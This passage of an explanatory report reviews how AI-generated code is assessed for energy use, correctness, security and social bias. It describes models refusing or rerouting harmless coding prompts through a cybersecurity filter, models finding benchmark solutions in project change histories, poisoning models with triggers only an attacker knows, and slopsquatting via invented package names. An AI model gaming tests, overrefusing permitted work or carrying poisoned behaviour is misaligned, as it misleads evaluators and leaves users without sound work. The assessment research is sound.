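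The same team asked an expert in energy-efficient software to solve four of the problems. They report that the expert's code beat every model's by at least 17%. However, the expert's lead over one of the six models, Speechless Codellama, was not statistically significant on any of the machines. The researchers also kept only problems that all six models solved, which leaves out harder problems where an expert might have had a larger advantage.

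*Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, nine of which compared generated code directly with human code. Eight found that the generated code did no better, and one had mixed results. Most of this evidence comes from short exercises and models that have since been replaced. LeetCode's reference solutions are also a demanding standard, since few programmers optimise their everyday code so carefully.

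### Asking for efficient code

One way to reduce the energy that generated code uses is to ask the model for a program that uses less. Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten recent models in *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*. They began with 21 prompts, kept the eight that worked best in a trial, and tested those on the same 878 problems in Python and C++. They measured energy only on problems that every model solved with every prompt. The best prompt for Python lowered energy use by 25%, and the best for C++, a different prompt, lowered it by 17%.

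In C++, one of IBM's Granite models improved by up to 57%, while no other model improved by more than 6.4%, so Granite probably accounts for most of the average improvement in that language. Granite was also one of the three models the team used to choose the prompts, which may have inflated its results.

The same request can have opposite effects on different models. Asking for a more energy-efficient version of a finished Python program cut energy use by 28% for MiniMax M3 but raised it by 74% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.6 Terra's programs barely changed, with savings of at most 5% in Python and under 2% in C++. This fits the earlier evidence from Masthan Ali and colleagues, who found no prompt that helped consistently. A firm that wants efficient code therefore has to measure the energy use of the programs it gets.

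Asking the model again also uses energy. In the comparison of 20 models, the best model's programs used 6.37 joules and the human-written ones 5.46. If one extra answer takes 0.34 Wh (1,224 joules) and closes that gap of 0.91 joules, the program has to run about 1,345 times to save as much energy as the request used. An agent task of 150 Wh would need about 593,000 runs. A script that someone uses once would not save enough energy to justify the request, but a busy web service could within a day.

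Efficient code can also be harder to maintain. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?* (Mitul and Opu, 2025) examined 216 pull requests in which coding agents explicitly dealt with energy. Projects accepted the optimisations less often than the other changes, largely because of their effect on maintainability.

### Counting the time saved

Supporters of coding tools may object that these calculations include the electricity a model uses but not the electricity it saves. If a programmer finishes in a day what used to take two weeks, the office computer runs for fewer hours.

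Masthan Ali and colleagues describe a study which estimated that Copilot cut development time from about 78 hours to just over five, while the model used 9.2 kWh. As a rough check, dividing 9.2 kWh by the 73 hours saved gives 126 watts, so Copilot saved energy if the programmer's work normally draws more than that. A laptop alone draws around 50 watts, which is too little to offset the model's electricity. Adding a large monitor, lighting and heating could easily bring the total above 126 watts.

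This assumes that everything stays switched off for the other 73 hours. More likely, the programmer starts another project and the total rises. Counting the whole carbon footprint of a replaced programmer as a saving would be even worse, because that person still eats, travels and heats a home.

Energy use needs to be compared with something, and the fairest comparison is between two ways of producing the same finished, tested software. Each total includes the energy used by the model, if there is one, by the programmer's equipment, and for any review and repairs. The assessor can report the hours saved separately, because subtracting them from the emissions would require guessing what people do with that time.

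## Testing whether the code is correct and secure, and whether the tests can be trusted

A program can comply with every licence, contain no secrets, use little electricity and still be incorrect. People disagree about whether correctness is an ethical matter. Xu and colleagues added code quality to their taxonomy only after 18.8% of their respondents brought it up. Two respondents wrote that they didn't mind where code came from as long as it worked and passed its tests.

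The case for treating code quality as an ethical concern rests on harm to people who didn't choose the tool and can't inspect the code. If generated code prints an invoice with the wrong total, the programmer or the customer will probably notice. But code that lets a stranger download a clinic's records may look fine to the clinic's programmer, and the patients suffer. There is also a case for leaving code quality out, since all software has faults and a company that sells a mediocre model and describes it accurately hasn't wronged its customers. If harm to others is the reason for including it, then it is wrong to expose people to faults that nobody tried to find, even though a fault isn't wrong in itself. An assessor then has to examine how well the maker, and later the user, tested the code.

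### How to measure correctness

Most measures of correctness rely on unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and check the result. A test for a function that adds tax to a bill might use prices of 10 and 20 with a tax rate of 10%, and check that the function returns 33. A task usually counts as solved only if the code passes every test.

Models give different answers to the same request, so testers often have a model try each task several times. They then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts at a task pass:

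pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task | Attempts that pass | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 60% | 75% |

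For task C, there are ten ways to pick two attempts, and six of them miss the one that passes, so pass@2 is 40%. Across all 20 attempts, the maker could truthfully report 50% (pass@1), 60% (pass@2) or 75% (pass@5). Someone who accepts the first answer can expect it to pass 50% of the time. The 75% is useful only to someone who can tell which of five attempts is right.

Unlike short exercises, SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, requires a model to find its way around a large project (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project as it stood before the fix and a description of the problem, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail until the problem is fixed. Others pass from the start and must still pass afterwards,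 to check that the fix broke nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers per task, and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that seemed fair.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark, for reasons explained below.

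More recent results come from narrower tests. Ruby on Rails (2026), which makes a popular toolkit for building websites, tested 17 models on its own tasks in September. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 92%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest, at 65%. Each model tried each task only three times, so differences of a few points mean little. Claude Fable 5 led Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark with 54.8%, according to the company's *Fable 5 is back*. The same model scored 90% on the Rails tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without details of the tasks.

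Scores also depend on which version of the product the testers used. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 10 points higher on APEX-SWE when it first came out. Anthropic then added a filter that flags requests related to cybersecurity, including some harmless coding and debugging, and sends them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or the filter sent them to the weaker model. On the Rails tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a job worded like a report from a security test, while Fable 5.1 fixed every fault in the same report. A buyer needs the score of the service as it is sold, including its filters, and the date of the test.

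### How to measure security

A correctness test checks that a program does what it should, while a security test has to check what an attacker could make it do, and nobody can list every attack. Reviewers can read the code, and static analysers can search it for dangerous patterns without running it. But methods that look only at the text are easy to fool. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that some existing security tests would pass a program if someone added the right comments.

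A more reliable method is to run the program and attack it, for instance by typing a database command into a login form. A successful attack shows that the program is vulnerable, but if the attack fails, a different one might still work. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) note in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

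The best-known early result comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by Copilot were vulnerable, as Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which well-known weaknesses were likely to arise, so the 40% does not estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable. The models behind Copilot have also changed since.

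A later study by Asare and colleagues tested Copilot only on tasks in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. Copilot reproduced the same vulnerability in about 33% of cases, according to Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They take this as a sign that Copilot does no worse than people, but almost any programmer or tool would compare well with a 100% failure rate.

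### Current agents on function and security together

A program that does nothing can't leak anything, so newer benchmarks count a task as a success only if the code both works and resists attack. Wu and colleagues started with 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' Java code. They removed the code around each one, first a function, then a whole file, then a larger part of the project, and had agents write it again each time. This produced 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security.

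The six agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. It both worked and resisted the attacks on 16.4% to 25.1%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on this combined measure. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports files from users. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploads with a tool that creates any type of object specified in the file, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same tool.

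The agents did best on memory safety, such as making sure that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. They succeeded on 34.3% of those tasks, but on only 0.7% of tasks where the danger was showing people information they shouldn't see. Checking the length of a list is part of writing code well, but the instructions didn't specify which information was confidential, which partly excuses the lower score. A human contractor could ask the client who is allowed to see what, but Wu and colleagues had switched off the agents' ability to ask questions.

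Every task contained a known trap, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones, so the results don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max wrote the instructions and helped write the tests. It finished in the middle of the six, so any advantage was probably small.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The table gives the share of tasks in each case. The figures for the first run are calculated from the reported changes.

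| Agent | Works, no reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Three of the four improved greatly with almost no downside, so some failures came from a missing instruction rather than missing knowledge. A firm can add a one-sentence reminder like this to the file of standing instructions its agents read. But most tasks still failed, and the reminder hardly helped with confidential information.

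A second model might catch some of what the first one misses. At least one of the six agents succeeded on 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), while the best single agent succeeded on 113.

Agents also write less secure code when similar code in the project is insecure. Sun and colleagues gave agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identical tasks in copies of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. In 96 other tasks, agents had to build a web application in a folder of unrelated ones, and the share of correct and secure solutions was only 3.4 points lower when those applications were insecure. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

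When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents attributed the choice to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment. When asked to look for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time, so a separate review seems well worth the effort. However, the researchers tried this only on code they knew was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms a review would raise.

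An agent's score on a public benchmark probably overstates how well it will do on an old, neglected code base. A firm with such a code base could make a copy of the project, restore a few vulnerabilities it has already fixed, and see whether the agent repeats them. It could also record which changes agents wrote, and later compare the number of faults found in them with the number found in human changes of similar size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks score controlled runs and don't follow accepted code through the life of a project.

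### Packages that don't exist

Programmers often install packages, ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation just fails, but an attacker can ask models for code, note the nonexistent packages they recommend and register malicious packages under those names. A developer who follows the same recommendation then installs the attacker's software. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

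Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. A similar study of 2024 models had found average rates of nonexistent packages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new study, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models.

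Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them small and open, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. The share fell to 11.5% when the models looked up relevant information before answering.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers count. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package. A program that uses the package scikit-image correctly contains the line "import skimage", but "skimage" is the wrong name to install. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such lines as invented packages. Correcting this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a detector flagged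 179 of 823 package names from local models, or 21.7%. Only about half of the flagged names did not exist, which puts the true rate nearer 11%. The rest were real registry entries that looked suspicious, including "skimage".

Attackers don't yet seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within roughly six months, and at least one of those carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the 25 to keep attackers out. But the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of models from four companies.

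Checking that a package exists doesn't protect a developer, because the attacker has already published one under the invented name. A careful developer also checks how old the package is, who maintains it and whether a known project links to it. Agents may install packages before anybody looks at them, so a firm can restrict them to an approved list. Churilov didn't test agents that search the registry before recommending a package. Such agents would presumably invent fewer names, but their searches would also find the attacker's package.

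### Whether developers with an assistant write less secure code

Everything so far concerns code that no person has revised. A developer might catch a model's mistakes, or might trust the model and stop checking for them. Five trials have compared people working with and without an assistant. Mousavi et al. and Jost et al. each ran one, and both summarise the three earlier trials, by Sandoval et al., Perry et al. and Asare et al.

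| Trial | Participants | Assistant | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10% more critical security bugs |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Less secure code, and more misplaced confidence in it |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | More secure code on the harder problem only |
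| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot | Code worked more often, with no significant change in security |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelance and industrial developers | Gemini, free or paid | No significant change in security |

The trials don't show that assistants reliably make code less secure, but they don't rule it out either. Jost and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but could easily have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 of their 189 participants for using the wrong tools or none, and 23 of the 30 had been told to use Gemini. If those people differed from the rest, excluding them made the comparison less fair. The clearest result was that experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Gemini didn't fully make up for a lack of experience.

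Mousavi and colleagues told their participants that they would evaluate the code for security, but only two of the 44 mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and many believed that their insecure code was secure. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that adding a single sentence to the prompt might have helped. When Mousavi and colleagues later tried prompts that addressed specific security problems, Copilot avoided some of the mistakes but not all.

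In all five trials, people worked on small tasks with a tool that made suggestions. The Copilot in Mousavi and colleagues' trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Developers now often hand over a whole task and look at the result afterwards, if at all, and no trial in the table tested that way of working.

### When the answers leak into the training data

A model can also score high because the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from public projects, and model makers train on the same projects, including the fixes.

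OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning identified the later version of the software that had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to vary its approach, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. A further check made sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

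A model that recites an answer was clearly trained on it, but a model may have learned from answers it can't recite. Testers can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the newer tasks suggests leakage, although those tasks may just be harder. If the training data is public, testers can search it directly. Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in their files so that model makers can find the files and leave them out of the training data. This works only if model makers look for the string.

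Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they couldn't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any further progress might have come from models memorizing more of the answers.

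In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests are too strict, which makes models look worse than they are. The engineers also judged that the tests in 9.4% of tasks checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix, and these opposite errors don't necessarily cancel out.

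The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason. Some models had found the solutions in the projects' change histories. Deleting those histories, as the KwaiKAT team did for its training tasks, would have prevented this. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, because the answers leaked through the test environment.

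OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch. If the tasks are kept private, models are less likely to have been trained on them. But outsiders can't check private tasks, and it took several rounds of outside scrutiny to discover how many of the public tasks were faulty.

A firm can avoid much of this by testing agents on its own closed code. It should first make sure that nobody has worked on that code with an assistant that trains on its users' code. It could then pick 50 problems that its programmers have already fixed, remove the change history and check that each test accepts more than one reasonable solution. If an agent solves 40 of the 50, its true success rate on similar problems is probably between 67% and 89%. That range is too wide to separate two good agents, but the tasks are the ones the firm cares about.

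### Where the training data came from

The ES-CodeGen taxonomy uses "contamination" to mean unverified inputs, not leaked tests. Xu and colleagues offered their 32 respondents six examples, and few would accept the less traceable ones. Nine would accept closed-source models among the inputs, and eight data from unknown sources.

Malicious files are the most obvious danger. BigCode scanned StarCoder2's data for malware before training, and a model's maker can report how many files such a scan removed. But an attacker doesn't need malware to influence a model. They could publish many ordinary-looking files that all use the same weak encryption, hoping that models will learn to recommend it. This is called poisoning, and a malware scanner would probably not flag these files.

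Professionals can fail to notice poisoned suggestions. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oh and colleagues studied 30 professionals. Those who used a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code. Sun and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks, but their results suggest that an attacker could also influence an agent without touching the training data, by planting insecure code in a project the agent works on.

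An assessor can ask which sources the maker accepted, whether it favoured projects with a known history, and how many suspicious files it removed. No test can show that a finished model is free of poisoning. A poisoned model may behave normally until a request contains some detail that only the attacker knows, and the assessor would have to guess that detail to find the fault.

Machine-written code is harder to judge as training data. Model makers often produce it on purpose, because they can generate as many examples as they like and keep only those that pass tests. It also contains no real person's email address unless the model that wrote it has memorised one. However, a filter that checks only whether code works will keep vulnerable code. In Wu and colleagues' first run, about 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions failed the security tests, and such a filter would have kept them all.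 Running security tests as well would remove many of them.

Makers also collect machine-written code without meaning to, since public repositories now contain a great deal of it and much of it is unlabelled. Agents repeat vulnerabilities they find in the project they are working on, and models may well pick up the same habits in training, though Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this because it involved no training. An assessor can ask how much of the training data the maker generated itself, which model it used and how it checked the results, but the share of machine-written code that came in with public code is usually unknown.

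When the machine-written material comes from another company's model, the practice is called distillation, and the smaller or newer model learns to imitate the stronger one's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Alibaba makes Qwen, so the accusation concerns several of the agents tested above.

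Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in July talks with the United States, had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government regards it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

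American companies have a fair complaint if someone agreed to their terms and then broke them. Their moral claim on the code itself is less clear, because they trained their own models on the work of programmers whom they mostly didn't ask. Those programmers lose out again under distillation, because someone who had their code removed from one company's dataset can't tell whether a second company's model has learned from it through a third company's answers. If a maker names its teacher models and the terms under which it used them, an assessor can check those claims. A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is poor evidence of distillation, because it could have picked up the name from the many conversations with both on the web.

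The word "contamination" can also confuse an assessor reading scores. The taxonomy covers whether the maker verified its sources, while ES-Trace, the later audit by Xu and colleagues, looks for evidence of "data quality and contamination checks". A developer might therefore do well on this aspect by explaining in detail how it removed test questions from its training data, without saying where any of the data came from, or by describing careful checks on every source, without mentioning test questions. Anyone who relies on the score has to read the quoted passage to see which kind of contamination it is about. An assessor starting afresh would do better to record verified sources, malicious files and leaked tests separately.

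The accuracy scores need similar care, because almost every model in the audit got the top score and a maker can earn it by publishing checkable test results. A SWE-bench Verified result would still be easy to check, even though OpenAI no longer considers the benchmark a useful measure of what a leading model can do.

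## Testing for social bias and unequal coverage

A program can do what its programmer asked and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a company asks a model for a function that scores applicants for a warehouse manager's job. The company mentions that each record contains the applicant's years of experience, whether they have a degree, their sex and their ethnicity. The model might write this:

```
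def score(applicant):
    points = applicant.years_experience * 2
    if applicant.has_degree:
        points += 5
    if applicant.sex == "male":
        points += 3
    return points
```

The function gives men three extra points that nobody asked for, so a man with a degree and five years' experience scores 18, while a woman with a degree and six years' experience scores 17. The function would still pass a test that checks only whether experience earns points. It would affect everyone who applies to any company that uses it, whereas a prejudiced manager can harm only their own applicants.

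The ES-CodeGen taxonomy classifies this as a problem of fairness, which it groups with diversity and representativeness under equity. Xu and colleagues surveyed 32 practitioners. Only 19 rated equity relevant or very relevant to ethical sourcing, but 25 of the 32 chose biased, toxic or stereotyped output as a likely consequence of neglecting it.

### Changing one attribute at a time

To measure bias, researchers first ask a model for programs that judge people. They run each program on a person's record, change one attribute and run it again. If x is everything else in the record, and a and b are two values of the attribute, the program f is biased when:

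f(x, a) ≠ f(x, b)

The usual summary is the code bias score, the share of programs that are biased.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) introduces 343 tasks for testing whether models write socially biased code. In one, the model has to write a function that decides whether someone would suit a career in journalism, using a record that includes the person's degree subject, communication skills, gender and religion. One generated function accepted people with journalism degrees unless they were transgender. Running the function on records that differ only in gender exposes this bias.

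A bias score depends on which programs count as biased and whether crashed programs stay in the total. Suppose an assessor collects 200 programs that choose applicants for interview, and ten of them crash. The assessor runs the other 190 on 1,000 records, then changes only the applicants' sex and runs them again. In 38 programs, at least one decision changes, so the score is 38/190, or 20%. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, call a program biased only if the decision changes for more than 10% of people. If 12 of the 38 programs don't exceed that threshold, and the assessor keeps the crashed programs in the total, the score becomes 26/200, or 13%.

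Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold can't be derived from theory. Their threshold avoids labelling a program biased over a few borderline cases, but a function that rejects 90 of 1,000 applicants because of their sex would pass. Assessors should therefore report how many people each program affects as well as how many programs are biased.

The choice of test records matters too. An assessor who changes sex only on young applicants' records will miss a rule that penalises only older women. Some researchers search the code for suspicious rules instead of running it. This can find rules that the test records never trigger, but may miss those written in an unexpected way.

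The model's settings can also change the result considerably. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased programs rose from about 28% to 65% for CodeLlama but fell from 40% to 19% for Google's codechat-bison. A buyer should test a model at the settings the product uses.

### The early tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, gave models two harmless functions, which selected cars and apples, and asked them to complete a third from its first line, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. A trained classifier labelled 82.64% of Codex's answers as biased. The figure for the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, was 9.36%, but that model was also much worse at programming and may often have failed to write a meaningful rule.

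These prompts showed that models would write openly bigoted code when led towards it. They reveal little about ordinary work, because a function with that name can hardly be completed fairly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* and wrote 334 more realistic tasks about income, employment and health insurance. They allowed the models to use any of the listed attributes. Across five models, the share of programs biased by gender ranged from 13.47% to 49.10%.

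When Huang and colleagues repeated the tasks, GPT-4-turbo's code was biased by age on 52.10% of tasks in one run and on 84.13% at least once in five runs. If every task had carried the same independent risk in each run, the second figure would have been about 97% (1 − 0.479⁵). The model therefore wrote fair code consistently on some tasks and was consistently at risk of writing biased code on others, so an assessor learns more from several attempts at many tasks than from an average alone.

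### Results from 2025 and 2026

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on coding tasks about hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. The models showed less bias over gender and race, which researchers have studied most, than over age, income and insurance. In admissions, most models favoured applicants whose parents had high incomes or doctorates. The models also had to write test cases, which meant inventing people to run a function on. When a test called for somebody at high risk of HIV, the models frequently made that person a Black man. Nine of the 11 models scored worse on test cases than on functions, so checking only the finished program can miss stereotypes in its tests.

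Bias can also be less visible than an "if" statement. Many companies train a small statistical model on past decisions instead of writing rules by hand, so the generated code only selects which columns of data to train it on. If those columns include sex, the small model can repeat past discrimination, even though no line of code explicitly favors men.

*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on seven datasets, comparing the rules they wrote with the code they wrote to train a statistical model. Sensitive attributes appeared in about 59% of cases for rules and about 88% for training code. The models selected among the attributes they were given. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89.1% of the sensitive ones but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones such as a person's favourite colour. When given 90 other attributes in a task about crime rates, it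 used sensitive ones in only 20% of its rules but still in 93% of its training code.

These percentages measure a risk of discrimination. Whether a small model that uses sex as an input treats men and women differently depends on its training data, and Bui and colleagues didn't train any such models. But a company that tests only short rule-writing tasks will probably underestimate how often its coding tool selects attributes such as sex.

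None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest model they identify by version is GPT-5 Mini, and Rabbi and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. A buyer therefore needs new figures for a current product.

### Whether instructions or feedback help

Telling the model to be fair has produced mixed results. The rows below come from different tasks, so only the two scores within each row are comparable.

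| Study and model | What the researchers added | Biased before | Biased after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 | An instruction without examples | 59.9% | 36.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Test results, in the best case | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Rabbi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | A request to think step by step and ensure fairness | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| Rabbi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Other agents that review and repair the code | 48.4% | 16.9% |
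| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o, sex in income predictions | A statement that sex is a protected attribute | 78% | 0% |

General instructions to be fair seem unreliable. Rabbi and colleagues also tried a team of agents with separate jobs, such as writing requirements and testing. Telling every agent to avoid social bias raised the score from 24.5% to 31.1%. They ran each task only once, so part of that rise may be chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. Bui and colleagues likewise found that asking generally for unbiased code did little, while forbidding sensitive attributes and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better.

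Naming the attribute probably helps because the model no longer has to work out which information it shouldn't use. A firm could name protected attributes in its agents' standing instructions, since the fairness rules already in such instructions mostly concern translation and accessibility. It would still need to test the result, because an instruction about sex may have no effect on age bias.

Feedback from a failed test is even more specific. *Bias Unveiled* (2024) reports that returning test results to the model significantly reduced bias in every model tested, while hints in the prompt did not. The repair agents in the table worked without test results. One agent listed the attributes the task required, and others checked the code against that list for up to three rounds. They almost eliminated bias by gender, race and religion, but bias by employment status fell only from 22.2% to 16.6%.

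It is harder to tell whether these remedies make programs less correct. Rabbi and colleagues report that correctness rose from 75.8% to 84.0% after the repairs, but they measured only whether a program uses the required attributes and leaves out the sensitive ones. Removing a sensitive attribute therefore automatically improves both the bias and correctness scores, and a program that applies the wrong income threshold can still count as correct.

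*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared code that nine open models wrote with and without reasoning first. Reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but the average quality score fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The score came from PyLint, which looks for likely errors and untidy style but doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do.

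The three models whose bias fell most also lost the most quality. CodeLlama's bias rate, for instance, fell from 78% to 21%, while its quality score fell from 0.47 to 0.14. The researchers' tool looked for biased rules in the code, so a broken or unfinished function could easily have counted as unbiased. Among the other models, bias fell only from about 60% to 52%, and quality rose slightly. Reasoning may therefore reduce bias less than the overall result suggests, and may not harm quality in most models.

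Reasoning about fairness also doesn't guarantee fair code. In one case, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias, then gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority. Sun and colleagues trained a detector to find biased reasoning and had the model rewrite that reasoning before coding. This cut bias by 84% on average, with little change in code quality as measured by PyLint. To check whether any such remedy makes code less correct, an assessor has to run ordinary correctness tests before and after applying it, alongside the bias tests.

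### What a bias score can hide

The wording of a test can create much of the bias it finds. In Chen and colleagues' credit tasks, 62% of GPT-4o's programs were biased by sex when the prompt required every listed attribute, compared with 21% when the model could choose which attributes to use. A programmer who insists that a lending program consider sex shares responsibility for the result. Every task in these tests involves judging people, which most everyday programming doesn't, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of all generated code discriminates.

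Some uses of an attribute are legitimate. A driving licence program has to check age, and a medical program may need a patient's sex to interpret a blood test. Rabbi and colleagues treat employment status and education as sensitive attributes, and these produced GPT-3.5's two highest scores, 33.2% and 34.6%, compared with 20.9% for gender. But a program that assesses claims for unemployment benefit has to consider whether the claimant has a job.

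Whether a program is biased depends as much on its purpose as on the attributes it uses. Almost all of GPT-4o's programs for predicting whether somebody earned over $50,000 counted as biased by age. Income varies with age, so using age may be reasonable in a statistical estimate, but the same rule could be discriminatory in a program that approves loans. An assessor should write down which attributes each task may use, and why, before looking at any code. A developer may also need sensitive data to check for discrimination, but in the sample that Bui and colleagues read by hand, every program used the attributes only to make predictions.

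Leaving an attribute out doesn't guarantee fairness either. A hiring function might subtract points for gaps in employment. Changing an applicant's sex would change nothing, yet the rule could exclude many women who had stopped work to raise children. To find this, an assessor has to compare outcomes across realistic groups of applicants:

selection ratio = share of women selected / share of men selected

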